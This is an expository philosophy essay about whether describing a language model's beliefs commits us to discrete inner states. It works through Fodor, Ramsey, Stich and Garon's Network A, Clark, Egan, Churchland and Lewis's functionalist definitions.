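# Whether describing a learned system's beliefs and goals commits us to physical states inside it

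## What is being asked when someone says a network believes something

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. People who build and study such models describe them as they describe one another, saying that a model knows, wants or is confused about something. For example, someone might say "the model believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" because the model answers "Paris" when users ask where the tower is and corrects a user who puts it in Rome. This behavior is easy to check, but it is harder to say what must be the case inside the model for the sentence to be true. Philosophers disagreed about the same question about people long before language models existed.

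### The network and the vocabulary

A neural network consists of simple units with connections between them. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good, and the weights then stay fixed. Activations are the values the units take while the network processes a particular input, so they change from one input to the next. There are therefore two places to look for a belief about the Eiffel Tower: the weights and the activations.

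Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, applies an older distinction between dispositional and occurrent attitudes to networks. A person's belief that Paris is the capital of France is dispositional, because they hold it even while asleep. An occurrent attitude is active at the time, such as a judgment someone is making right now. On his account, a network's weights would encode dispositional attitudes and its activations occurrent ones. The Eiffel Tower sentence is most naturally read as describing a dispositional belief, since it does not seem to become false whenever nobody is running the model.

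Belief is a propositional attitude, meaning an attitude to a proposition, which is roughly what "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" has in common with its French translation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the standard form as "S A that P", where S is the subject, A the attitude and P the proposition. Two people can have different attitudes to the same proposition, as when one doubts it and the other hopes it is true. Chalmers argues that interpreting a network requires identifying both the attitude and the proposition. Knowing which concepts are active isn't enough to identify the proposition, because concepts for killing and for human beings could be active in an instruction to kill people or in one to spare them. Even a complete proposition might be something the system believes, has as a goal, or merely supposes for the sake of an inference.

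Chalmers avoids the separate dispute over whether a network has a mind by using a broader category. His "generalized propositional attitudes" cover even a thermostat that represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. Someone who objects to the word "belief" for a machine can take it in this broader sense and still ask whether attributing beliefs to a network commits us to physical states inside it.

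Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting what people do by their beliefs and desires. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, Jay wants to avoid Sally and has just heard that she will be at a party, so his friends predict, without looking inside his head, that he will stay away. But many philosophers think that the practice applies a theory, with laws and theoretical terms, and they call the theory "folk psychology" too. Such a theory could be false, and the things it posits could turn out not to exist, as happened with phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning released. A practice that makes no claim about what goes on inside people is much less likely to fail in that way.

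### Vehicles, contents and the word "feature"

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content. On a map, the lines are the vehicle and the territory they stand for is the content. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) defines the vehicle as the internal symbol, signal or aspect of activity whose function is to encode a content. The content is the outside condition that the vehicle represents, which may be an object, a property or a whole proposition. Vehicles act on other vehicles and eventually produce the output, and we make sense of this causal chain by referring to what the vehicles represent.

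Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, often use the word "feature" both for something inside a network and for what it represents. Williams (2024), in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, collected examples from two well-known papers. Olah and colleagues (2020) wrote that "features are connected by weights", which puts features inside the network, but they also used the word for things a neuron might detect in a picture, such as a cat's whiskers. Elhage and colleagues (2022) gave the colour red and a dog snout as examples of features, but elsewhere called features directions in activation space. Activation space has one axis for each unit, so a whole pattern of activity is a point in it, and a direction is a particular mixture of units rather than a colour or a part of an animal.

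"The model has a feature for the Eiffel Tower" could mean that the model picks out the tower in its input, or that somebody has found a direction that carries the information. These claims need different evidence. Williams and colleagues accordingly separate the question of which contents a model represents from the question of what carries those contents (their vehicles). Two people can agree completely about the content and still disagree about whether any one thing in the model carries it. Williams and colleagues also ask how vehicles for objects and properties combine into vehicles for facts. The Eiffel Tower example raises this question because a direction for the tower and a direction for Paris are not, by themselves, a vehicle for the claim that the tower is in Paris.

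### Referring to a belief

If a model has a belief about the Eiffel Tower, the belief is about an iron tower in France. The word "belief", when someone applies it to the model, refers to a state or property of the model, if it refers to anything. This raises two questions, and answering one does not answer the other. A theory of content has to explain why a state is about the Eiffel Tower and not about tower-shaped things in general, while a theory of reference has to explain what the word "belief" refers to.

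A speaker can also refer to a physical thing without describing it as physical. A detective who says "the thief came in through the window" may be referring to the gardener without knowing that the gardener did it. The identity theorists of the 1950s, who held that mental processes are brain processes, relied on this point when critics objected that "sensation" does not mean the same as "brain process". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Mind/Brain Identity Theory* recounts their reply that two expressions can differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing, as "lightning" and "motion of electric charges" do. J.J.C. Smart, one of these theorists, called vocabulary "topic-neutral" when it leaves open whether the thing in question is physical. Someone who talks about a model's belief may likewise be referring to some of its weights without knowing anything about weights.

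The noun "belief" may not name a thing inside the network, because some nouns only look like names of things. Smart compared mental images to the average plumber. Sentences about the average plumber can be true even though no such person exists, because facts about ordinary plumbers make them true.

Much therefore depends on the speaker's wording. The predicate "believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" applies to the model as a whole, but the noun phrase "the belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" looks like the name of an item the model contains. English speakers switch between the two as easily as they switch from "Ada limps" to "Ada's limp", though a limp is not an object inside Ada.

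If Galileo believes that the earth moves, it seems to follow that there is something he believes. The first claim can be written *B(g, p)*, with *g* for Galileo and *p* for the proposition that the earth moves, and the second *∃x B(g, x)*, "there is an x that Galileo believes". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how philosophers draw an ontology, a list of what exists, from inferences like this one. But the x here is a proposition, which Sara can believe as well, so it can hardly be a state in Galileo's head. A claim about an inner state has a different form: there is a state *s* of the system that has the content *p* and functions as a belief. That claim does not follow from *∃x B(g, x)*. Some philosophers dispute even the inference to propositions, on the ground that one can fear that the earth moves without fearing any proposition.

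The noun phrase "the belief" comes closer to naming an inner state, though how much closer is debatable. Sometimes it just means the proposition, as when we say that Galileo and Sara have the same belief. Moltmann (2013), in *Abstract Objects and the Semantics of Natural Language*, takes nouns of this type to refer to "attitudinal objects", which are as concrete as events but distinct from them, and which belong to one particular agent. On this view the phrase refers to something, but not obviously to a piece of mechanism. Stich, in *Beliefs as Mental Sentences*, stresses that philosophers who think beliefs are sentences in the brain propose this as the best hypothesis about belief, given a range of facts that includes how people talk. They do not claim to have found it in the ordinary concept.

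### Presupposing a state and entailing one

A speaker can become committed to the existence of an inner state by saying something that entails it, or by presupposing it (taking it for granted). One statement entails another if the second is true whenever the first is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) gives a definition in the spirit of the philosopher P.F. Strawson, on which one statement presupposes another if the second is true whenever the first is *either true or false*.

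The usual test for presupposition is negation. "It's the knave that stole the tarts" entails that the knave did something illegal and presupposes that there is a knave. "It isn't the knave that stole the tarts" no longer entails that he did something illegal, but it still presupposes that there is a knave. The presupposition normally remains in a question or after "maybe" too. A speaker can cancel it by adding that there is no knave, but only when the original claim is under a negation or something similar. Without one, as in "It's the knave that stole the tarts, but there is no knave", the addition sounds wrong.

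"The model's belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris caused this answer" presupposes that the model has the belief, because denying that the belief caused the answer still implies that the model has it. By contrast, "the model does not believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" does not imply an inner state with that content. So if "the model believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" requires such a state, it entails the state rather than presupposing it. Denying that the model believes this may still presuppose that the model is the sort of thing that has beliefs, much as "Julius is not a bachelor" suggests that Julius is an adult male, but it does not imply that the model has a state for this particular fact.

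Suppose "the model's belief" is meant to refer to a separate inner state, and no such state exists. Bertrand Russell held in 1905 that "the King of France is bald" is false because it contains the false claim that France has a king. By the same reasoning, "the model's belief caused this answer" is false. Strawson replied in 1950 that a sentence can lack a truth value when its description fails to refer, so on his view the sentence about the model is neither true nor false. The predicate "believes that p" is a simpler case. If it entails a separate state and there is none, the Eiffel Tower sentence is false, however well the model answers questions about Paris.

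Intuition does not settle the dispute between Russell and Strawson. PhilPapers' *presuppositional account of descriptions* notes that many people find Strawson's view plausible for the bald king but much less plausible for "the King of France is sitting in that chair". "The model's belief about the tower sits in layer 20" seems closer to the chair example. A researcher who examines layer 20 and finds nothing relevant will probably call the claim false without first deciding whether models have beliefs.

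Rumfitt (1998), in *Presupposition*, distinguishes Strawson's notion of presupposition from a looser one, called pragmatic presupposition. Robert Stalnaker, its best-known advocate, shifted attention from what sentences presuppose to what speakers presuppose, meaning the assumptions they expect their audience to share. Two engineers who both treat "the model's belief" as shorthand can use the phrase without either supposing that it names a part of the network.

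### How much a belief report can require

The requirements that a belief report might place on the mechanism come in four strengths, and each adds something to the one before.

1. Some physical process produces the behaviour. For the Eiffel Tower sentence, this means that something in the hardware makes the model give the right answers about where the tower is. A vast lookup table would do, if it gave the same answers.
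2. Some inner state also plays the role of the belief. Text about the tower typically brings the state about, and the state works together with others, for instance with a goal of planning a day's sightseeing, to produce suitable output. It may be spread over most of the weights and overlap with the states behind thousands of other facts.
3. The model also has a separate state for this belief. The state for the tower's location could be at work in one answer and idle in the next, and it would be a different state from the one for the Colosseum being in Rome.
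4. A particular, named mechanism also does the job. Someone might claim, say, that a certain block of weights holds the tower's location and that the model retrieves it at a certain point in the sentence.

Refuting one version of the claim does not refute the weaker versions. If the block of weights turns out to do something else, the model may still have a separate state for the tower somewhere else. If it has no separate states at all, some tangled overall state may still play the role. But good evidence for the named mechanism is also evidence for all the weaker versions above it in the list.

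In ordinary usage, saying that someone believes something tends to commit the speaker to little about what is inside the believer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Rudolfo, an imaginary alien of unknown construction who settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. It seems natural to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points, although nobody knows what is in his head. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a view of attitudes such as belief "superficial" if attributing an attitude commits the speaker to no particular internal state, and "deep" if it does. Someone can hold a superficial view of one kind of state and a deep view of another. *How Beliefs are like Colors*, a doctoral dissertation, distinguishes the attitudes that people attribute to each other in ordinary life from the cognitive states that some scientists posit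 under the same name. An engineer who says "the model believes" in casual conversation could therefore be claiming much less about its internal states than when using the same words in a paper.

Philosophers take four positions on what is required for a model to believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Realists about separate inner states, led by Jerry Fodor, hold that the model must contain a state that has that content and functions as a belief. Functionalists in the style of David Lewis hold that "belief" refers to whatever state plays the causal role that common sense gives to beliefs. Interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett hold that the model has the belief if attributing it captures a pattern in the model's behavior that a description of its machinery would miss. Other philosophers treat the content as a tool that the person describing the model assigns to a mechanism to explain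 how it performs its task.

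## The view that beliefs are separate inner states

Of the four positions, Jerry Fodor's requires the most of the machinery. It starts from everyday explanations, such as the example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* that Mary walked to the refrigerator because she believed there was orange juice in it and wanted to drink some. Fodor took such explanations to be true, and the beliefs and desires in them to be causes of what people do. On his representational theory, Mary has an inner representation that means there is orange juice in the refrigerator, and her belief is a certain relation she has to that representation. Her desire is a different relation to a different representation. Her mind uses the first representation roughly as a record of how things are, which makes that relation a belief, and the second roughly as a target to bring about,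 which makes that relation a desire.

### Sentences in the head

Fodor thought that these representations have parts and a grammar, as sentences do, and he called the system the language of thought. Crane, in *The Language of Thought*, stresses that defenders mean this literally. They hold that anyone who has a belief has a sentence with the same content "written" in their head. The sentence need not look like writing, just as a letter saved on a disk doesn't look like a letter. But it has to be a physical structure that the system can copy, compare and combine, because Fodor treated thinking as computation over such structures, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor* explains.

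Suppose a system holds one string that means "if there is snow in the mountains, the train will be late" and acquires another that means "there is snow in the mountains". A simple rule can match the second string against the "if" part of the first and write down the rest. The rule depends only on the shapes of the strings, yet if both strings are true, the new one is too. The theory's main attraction is that it explains how a belief can have effects that make sense given its content, although no physical process can respond to a content directly.

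Even so, Fodor did not require a stored sentence for every true belief report. Most people believe that 4,817 is greater than 12 but have never thought about it. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, points out that there are not enough inner symbols to cover everything a person believes in this way. Defenders of the language of thought therefore divide beliefs into core beliefs, which occur in actual thinking and have their own symbols, and derivative beliefs, which are only dispositions. Egan adds that nobody had explained how the two are connected, or how a derivative belief enters a train of thought. A Fodorian could accept that a language model believes the Eiffel Tower is not in Peru without expecting to find a separate state for that belief, since only core beliefs require one.

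### Alice, Clouseau and the car keys

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) gave a much-discussed argument for separate states that does not depend on inner sentences. They argued that we already assume such states when we explain people's behaviour by their beliefs. They called this assumption propositional modularity: attitudes are "functionally discrete, semantically interpretable, states that play a causal role" in producing other attitudes and behaviour. "Semantically interpretable" means that each state has a content we can give in a "that" clause. "Functionally discrete" means, roughly, that one such state can appear, disappear or have effects without the others.

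Alice wants to send some e-mail and believes she can do it from her office. She also wants to talk to her research assistant and believes he will be there. Either pair of attitudes would be enough to make her go to the office, and she goes. We ordinarily suppose there is a fact about why she went. She may have gone only to see the assistant, even though she also wanted to send e-mail and might have gone for that alone.

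The other example is about inference. Inspector Clouseau believes that the butler claimed to have spent the evening at the village hotel and to have come back on the morning train. He also believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. He concludes that the butler is lying. He might have inferred this from his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both, and again we suppose that one of these actually happened. If he used only the belief about the train, then his belief about the hotel played no part in his reasoning, even though he had held it for a long time and it bears directly on the question.

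The argument depends on these cases because their explanations are contrastive. "Alice went for the assistant and not for the e-mail" cannot be true unless something distinguishes the attitude that caused her action from the one that didn't. A description of her overall tendencies does not capture this difference, since she is disposed to go to the office either way. We ask for the same kind of fact when we ask whether a language model refused a request because it believed the request was harmful or because it believed it was being tested.

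Ramsey and colleagues added two considerations. The first is that a person, Henry in their example, can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator, which suggests that people can lose beliefs one at a time. They allowed that nobody could acquire this belief without knowing about cars, keys and refrigerators. The second is that common-sense generalizations are about the contents of beliefs. For example, people who see a dog nearby typically come to believe that there is a dog nearby. The predicate "believes that there is a dog nearby" is therefore projectable, meaning that it picks out a real kind, so we can expect what we learn from some members of the class to hold for others.

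Older models of memory fit this view well. In the kind of semantic network that Allan Collins and Ross Quillian described in 1972, every proposition has its own node with labelled links to the concepts involved. A modeller can delete one proposition without changing the rest, and can tell whether any given search through the network activated the proposition that cats have paws.

### A network that knows about dogs, cats and fish

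Ramsey and colleagues then built a network for which, they argued, such questions have no answer. Network A has 16 input units, 1 output unit, and 4 hidden units between them. It judges sixteen short propositions, ten true and six false. Each proposition enters as a string of sixteen ones and zeros, eight for the subject and eight for the predicate.

| Proposition | Subject code | Predicate code | Correct answer |
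|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 | 00001111 | true |
| Dogs have paws | 11000011 | 00110011 | true |
| Fish have scales | 11110000 | 00110000 | true |
| Cats have gills | 11001100 | 00000011 | false |
| Fish have eggs (Network B only) | 11110000 | 11001000 | true |

Each hidden unit adds up its inputs, multiplied by the weights on the connections, together with a constant of its own called a bias. In the standard form of such networks, the activation of hidden unit *j* is

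*h*ⱼ = *f*(Σᵢ *w*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ),

where *x*ᵢ is the value of input *i*, *w*ᵢⱼ the weight from that input to the hidden unit, *b*ⱼ the bias, and *f* a function that squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. The output unit does the same with the four hidden activations. Ramsey and colleagues trained the network by back-propagation, a procedure that repeatedly nudges the weights and biases so as to reduce the error. They stopped when it gave an output above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. It also got right two propositions outside its training set, accepting "cats have legs" and rejecting "cats have scales".

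Network A uses many of the same weights to judge different propositions. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, the network has 68 weights and 5 biases. Inputs of 0 contribute nothing to the sums, so "dogs have fur" uses only 8 of the 16 inputs and 32 of the 64 weights that lead to the hidden units. "Dogs have paws" also uses 8 inputs, 6 of them the same, so the two propositions share 24 of those 32 weights. All the propositions share the biases and the weights to the output. Changing a shared weight to remove the information about fur will therefore also shift the network's answers about paws. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that no distinct part of the network represents any one proposition, and that it "simply makes no sense" to ask whether the representation of a particular proposition played a causal role in a particular answer.

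Ramsey and colleagues trained a second network, Network B, in the same way but with a seventeenth proposition, that fish have eggs. In a semantic network, the difference would be one extra node. The differences between Networks A and B are many and widespread, and none of them corresponds to the additional belief. Further networks trained with a few propositions more or fewer would each have different weights again, though all would store the information that dogs have fur. Yet according to Ramsey and colleagues, these networks share no projectable feature that can be stated in the vocabulary of connectionism, the approach that models the mind with networks of this type. In that vocabulary they are a "chaotically disjunctive set", which can be described only as a list of alternative arrangements of weights. The networks all give a high output for the same input code, but the shared belief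 is supposed to explain that behaviour. Ramsey and colleagues credit this way of putting the point to Fodor.

The comparison of A with B is weaker than it looks. Separate training runs usually end in different weights unless they start from the same ones, even when the propositions are identical, so we can't attribute all the widespread differences to the extra belief. The input codes also allow a much tidier addition. None of the first sixteen propositions switches on the ninth input unit, but "fish have eggs" does. Someone could therefore add this belief to Network A by hand, setting the four weights leading from the ninth input so that the hidden units respond to "fish have eggs" exactly as they do to "fish have scales". The answers to the original sixteen would not change. This works only because of how the propositions happen to be coded, and it would not work for "fish have paws", which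 has no input unit of its own. Still, it shows that a network with thoroughly mixed storage can gain a single belief separately, as Henry does, and that comparing two finished networks is a poor way to find out whether it can.

### What follows, and on what conditions

Ramsey and colleagues argued that if a certain family of connectionist models gives the best account of human belief and memory, then nothing in us corresponds to the attitudes of common sense, and beliefs, like phlogiston, do not exist. Concluding that beliefs do not exist because the theory that posits them is false requires a separate argument about reference. Ramsey and colleagues thought it was far too early to say whether the models were right. They also expected critics of connectionism, including Fodor, to welcome the conditional and argue that because people plainly have beliefs, the models must be wrong.

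The models have to meet three conditions.

1. They store information in a widely distributed way, so that nobody can isolate the representation of a single proposition in the weights, biases and hidden units.
2. Their individual hidden units do not stand for anything we could comfortably name. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky called such units "subsymbolic".
3. Their builders offer them as models of cognition itself and not as accounts of how some other cognitive system is implemented.

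The last condition limits the argument to cases where the network description competes with the description in terms of beliefs, as the kinetic theory of heat competed with the theory that heat is a fluid called caloric. If a network merely implements a system of inner sentences, the two descriptions don't compete, and Fodor can be right about the sentences however tangled the weights are. Similarly, a computer can be described in terms of its word processor or its circuits, and failing to find paragraphs among the transistors doesn't refute a claim about paragraphs.

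This condition has to take a different form for a language model. A company that sells one is not proposing a theory of human memory, and questions about the model's own beliefs are about the network itself. The question is then whether some higher-level description of the same network, with separate belief-like states, is also true. The 1990 argument doesn't settle that for any network larger than the one it was based on.

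### Three places to look for the missing beliefs

Some critics replied that the networks were toy models that would not scale up to thousands of propositions. They also objected that the networks could not learn a single new fact without massive retraining, whereas Henry needs only to hear where the keys are. Ramsey and colleagues disputed some of this but thought they didn't need to. If networks of this sort are bad models of memory, then the "if" part of their conditional is false, but that does not refute the conditional.

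In the more important objections, critics accept the networks but argue that they may contain discrete beliefs. The beliefs might be stored in a code that nobody has noticed. A computer can store one sentence in pieces at scattered memory addresses, and an engineer who inspects the memory may have no idea where the sentence is, but someone who knows enough about the system can erase that sentence and no other. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that they could not rule out something similar in a trained network, and that finding it would seriously undermine their argument. They held only that the burden of proof lay with the critic. That was a reasonable position in 1990, but it makes their central claim depend on evidence, which researchers can now seek by intervening on the insides of far larger networks.

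The computer example doesn't fully support the critic, though. The sentence is scattered across many addresses, but each address holds a piece of only one sentence, whereas in Network A the same weights serve many propositions. This overlap makes the beliefs harder to separate, but not impossible. Similarly, it is sometimes possible to recover the sound of a violin from a recording in which a piano plays throughout. Whether a network's beliefs can be separated in a similar way depends on how the overlap is structured in that network.

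Another suggestion was to identify the belief with the pattern of activation across the hidden units. When Network A receives "dogs have fur", for example, its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. Ramsey and colleagues answered that activation patterns are too short-lived to be beliefs, which last even when nobody is using them. A network like theirs has one pattern at a time and loses it when the next input arrives.

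That leaves the lasting disposition to produce the pattern, which would belong to the weights, as dispositional beliefs do on Chalmers's account. Ramsey and colleagues agreed that such dispositions endure but denied that they are separate. Clouseau's belief about the train can have an effect while his belief about the hotel has none. But in Network A, the disposition to respond in one way to one input is functionally inseparable from the disposition to respond in another way to another. They could not see what it would mean to say that the second disposition did, or did not, contribute to the first response.

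This reply is stronger than the one about activation patterns. Egan objects that nobody has shown why standing beliefs and beliefs in use should get the same treatment, and the language-of-thought theorist, who distinguishes core from derivative cases, doesn't treat them alike either. But treating them differently still doesn't identify which standing belief Clouseau drew on. Network A is also poorly suited to answering that question, because it never uses one stored proposition to reach another. It receives a proposition and outputs a judgement on it. Nothing in the network corresponds to Clouseau putting two things together, so its failure to settle his case may be due to its simplicity as much as to its method of storage.

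### Which belief was the cause?

Andy Clark thought that we can tell which belief caused an action without finding a separate inner state for it. He proposed this in *Radical Ascent* (1991), part of a published exchange with Stich, whose reply, *Do True Believers Exist?*, first sets out the proposal. Clark counts a belief as a cause of an action if the agent would not have acted without it. If someone sees a car crash and dials 999, the British emergency number, their belief that there was a crash is a cause because they would not have dialled without it. Their belief that cats have fur is not a cause, since they would have dialled anyway. We can work this out without examining the person's brain. For a system to be a believer, Clark also required that it grasp the concepts involved and have a conscious mental life.

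Stich replies by returning to the Clouseau example. Suppose Clouseau reached his conclusion because of his belief about the train, and his belief about the hotel played no part. Without the belief about the train, he might well have reached the same conclusion, because the belief about the hotel might have come to mind and led him to it. In that case, Clark's test wrongly implies that the belief about the train was not a cause. Stich remarks that such cases are ordinary, since people often have several sufficient grounds for one conclusion, and simple counterfactual accounts of causation do badly whenever an effect is overdetermined in this way.

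Suppose each belief would always have led Clouseau to the inference if the other had been missing. Then "he would not have drawn the inference without the train belief" is false, and so is the same claim about the hotel belief, whether he used the train belief, the hotel belief or both. The test therefore gives the same result in three cases that we take to be different. We can repair it by stipulating that the hotel belief stays idle and then asking what would have happened without the train belief. But to do that, we must already know what it is for a belief to be idle, and that is the difference in the process which Ramsey and colleagues said common sense requires.

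It is also unclear how to remove a belief from a network. We can retrain the network without one proposition, or edit some weights until it gives the wrong answer, but the resulting networks will differ in what else they get wrong. Clark's test has a definite result only once we decide which one counts as "the same network without the belief". In the crash example any choice would work, which is perhaps why the proposal looks so natural there.

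In *Beyond Eliminativism*, Clark offers another defence, which does not depend on the test. He argues that a good higher-level description can group together mechanisms that are physically quite unlike, and that belief talk may do this even if it fails to pick out discrete states of processing. The complaint was that networks storing "dogs have fur" have nothing in common that a connectionist could name, but they may not need to if grouping them is useful at another level of description. In *Dealing in Futures*, Clark goes further and accepts Paul and Patricia Churchland's forecast that science will explain the mind with representations quite unlike sentences, but denies that this counts against folk psychology. These arguments would allow us to say that Clouseau believes the hotel is closed, but not whether he used that belief.

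### Does common sense say anything about inner structure?

If Network A has no separate state for each proposition, that undermines belief talk only if such talk requires separate states *in the network's own terms*, and Egan denies that it does. She grants Ramsey and colleagues something like propositional modularity, and she grants that folk psychology is a theory about the inner causes of behaviour, which many of its other defenders deny. But she rejects the inference that if no discrete substructure represents a proposition, the representation of that proposition has no effects. The inference holds only if a representation spread over many weights has no effects, and Ramsey and colleagues gave no argument for that.

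She also argues that a single item in one science need not correspond to a single item in the science below it. For example, geneticists say that a gene causes sickle-cell anaemia, and they would be right even if the structure that realizes the gene were, to a biochemist, an arbitrary collection of molecules. The example is poorly chosen, because the mutation changes one letter in the gene for part of haemoglobin and biochemists can trace its effects in detail, but her general point does not depend on it. She also cites a very simple network, described by Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel, that stores its representations in a distributed form and yet can gain or lose them one at a time. If that is correct, distributed storage is compatible with functional discreteness, and condition 1 in the list above is not enough to rule out separate beliefs.

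Egan calls her reading of folk psychology "minimalist". On this reading, beliefs are internal states with contents, defined by generalizations about their typical causes and effects. For example, if someone wants something and believes that only a certain action will get it, they will, other things being equal, take that action. None of these generalizations is about how the states are realized. Egan supports the reading with evidence from developmental psychology. Children attribute beliefs and desires competently by the age of six or seven, but show no sign of having any opinion about the structure of those states. Adults also agree about who believes what without knowing what beliefs are made of.

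On this reading, an entire population could still lack beliefs, but only if its members were something like remote-controlled robots. Egan imagines a robot that behaves exactly as a person does because Martian scientists control its limbs and speech from a distance. Its behaviour would not come from inner states of its own with the right causal roles, so behaving like a person would not make it a believer. Under minimalism, then, having beliefs takes more than a pattern in behaviour, but it does not require a visible part for each belief.

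The evidence from children supports this less firmly than Egan suggests. A six-year-old has no theory of how beliefs are realized, but people can be committed to things they have never considered. Anyone who says that Alice went for the assistant and not for the e-mail implies that she had two attitudes and that only one of them caused her to go. If nothing in a system, at any level, made that true, the explanation would fail, even if the speaker knew no cognitive science. The minimalist can accept this and still insist that the difference need not show up as a discrete part when the system is described in connectionist terms. Egan and Ramsey and colleagues would then disagree mostly about how far from the weights we may look for the difference.

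*In Defence of Folk Psychology* (Jackson and Pettit, 1990) reaches a similar verdict by arguing directly that beliefs and desires exist. The Churchlands had said that they might not. Jackson and Pettit reply that the practice of inferring situations, attitudes and behaviour from one another fixes what beliefs and desires are, and that we very likely have states of that kind. A completed neuroscience would then include beliefs rather than eliminate them. Jackson and Pettit accept that folk psychology is a theory but take it to be about roles, so neuroscientists could find almost any mechanism behind those roles.

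Both sides so far assume that folk psychology is a definite body of claims, and that we can check whether it includes a claim about structure. Stich and Ravenscroft (1994), in *What is folk psychology?*, doubt this. The phrase can refer to something outside the head, either the platitudes about the mind that people readily accept or a tidy theory that systematizes them. It can also refer to whatever inside people's heads enables them to predict one another. Stich and Ravenscroft call these the external and internal readings.

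On the internal reading, folk psychology may not be capable of being false. Stich and Ravenscroft borrow Fodor's story about a little man in the head who looks up how to tie shoelaces in a book. Instructions such as "take the left free end in the left hand" can be good or bad for tying shoes, but they are neither true nor false. Our ability to predict people might likewise rest on instructions alone, or on a connectionist network whose contents do not correspond to any particular set of propositions. That possibility is awkward for an eliminativist who starts from connectionism, because the more the brain resembles Network A, the less likely it is to contain a theory of belief that could be mistaken.

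The external reading gives us claims to test, but there may be several equally simple ways to systematize the platitudes, and they may differ in their deeper concepts. Propositional modularity is an example. Ordinary speakers accept the stories about Alice and Clouseau without saying that attitudes are functionally discrete. Philosophers add that claim to make sense of the stories. A different systematization might appeal only to a difference in the reasoning process, or treat some questions of the form "which belief was it?" as having no answer. It would then fit our judgements equally well without this claim about inner structure.

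### Churchland's maps

Paul Churchland thought that common sense was wrong about how minds represent, and he had an alternative to offer. From about 1986 he worked out an account of knowledge based on artificial neural networks. Matthew J. Brown, writing in April 2026 on the Blog of the APA's *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now*, argues that it is a necessary starting point for thinking about language models. (Brown notes that Churchland chaired his dissertation committee.)

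On Churchland's view, training gives a network a map. The map has one dimension for each unit in the layer, and it preserves relations of similarity and difference among the things the network responds to. A network that learns to sort pictures of faces as male or female develops a space of possible faces. Typical male and female faces occupy dense regions, which serve as the network's concepts, and ambiguous faces fall near the border. Churchland took thinking to be the transformation of one pattern of activation into another. A network draws a conclusion from incomplete evidence when it reaches the right region from a noisy or partial input, a process he called vector completion.

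A map carries information without having a separate part for each fact. Fifty towns on a road map determine 1,225 distances, but no distance has its own mark. Moving one town changes forty-nine of them at once. If a network's knowledge is like this, reports of its beliefs may be accurate, as statements read off a map are, even though no separate item inside it corresponds to each report. Fodor's theory and propositional modularity would then both be false of that network, but the network would still represent the world physically.

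Brown uses Churchland's account to answer two arguments about language models. One is that they don't reason, because reasoning must proceed in sentence-like steps. The other is that they don't know anything, because they lack a model of the world. If Churchland is right, transforming activation patterns in a well-organized space is reasoning, and the space is the model of the world. Brown's answer is only as persuasive as Churchland's theory, and he allows that these views may not hold up under closer scrutiny. He also holds that the technical changes since 1986, including the transformer design behind current language models, mostly don't matter philosophically.

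At least one of those changes matters to the dispute about separate beliefs. A transformer computes activations for every position in the text it is processing, and later positions can draw on the activations at earlier ones. So if a prompt states that the hotel is closed and, some lines later, that the train is out of service, the network has distinct activations for the two statements at the same time, and it makes sense to ask which of them its conclusion about the butler drew on. Ramsey and colleagues' remark that a network has at most one activation pattern at a time was a fair description of Network A, but it is misleading about a transformer. It still applies to some extent to what the model learned in training, because that information is stored in weights that many facts share.

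## The view that mental terms refer to whatever plays a causal role

Egan, Jackson and Pettit take a belief to be a state with certain typical causes and effects, and leave it to neuroscientists to find out what that state consists of. Their view relies on the identity theorists' point that a speaker can refer to a physical state without describing it as physical. J.J.C. Smart developed this point for reports of sensations in 1959, and David Lewis later turned it into a general method for defining mental terms.

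### Topic-neutral descriptions

Smart suggested that someone who reports an orange after-image means roughly that something is going on in them that is like what goes on when they are awake, with their eyes open, and there is an orange in front of them in good light. The paraphrase is topic-neutral because the "something" could be a process in the brain or in an immaterial soul.

Resemblance doesn't help much with beliefs, because believing that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris isn't obviously like anything. In *Reduction of Mind* (1994), Lewis instead describes a mental state as the occupant of a causal role, meaning the state that in fact has the specified causes and effects. He credits Smart with this kind of description. This description alone allows the occupant to be neural activity, a pattern of currents on a silicon chip, or "the jangling of an enormous assemblage of beer cans".

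### From platitudes to a definition

In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, Lewis (1972) introduces the method with a detective story. A detective tells a group of guests that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. X was once Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, Y set a time bomb in the attic, and so on. The guests have never heard these names, but by the end they understand them, because "X" means whoever did the things that X does in the story. If Plum, Peacock and Mustard turn out to have done all this, then X is Plum. The detective could have avoided the names by beginning "There are three people such that...".

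Lewis treats common-sense psychology as a story of this kind about mental states. His method has five steps.

1. Collect the platitudes about how mental states, stimuli and behaviour cause one another. Include only what everyone knows, and knows that everyone else knows.
2. Join them into one long sentence. Some platitudes may be false, so it is safer to use a sentence that is true if most of them are.
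3. Replace each mental term with a variable, and leave all the other words alone.
4. Put "there are states *x*, *y*... such that" at the front. The result is a Ramsey sentence, which takes its name from the philosopher Frank Ramsey.
5. Define each mental term as the name of the state that fills its place, provided that only one set of states makes the sentence true.

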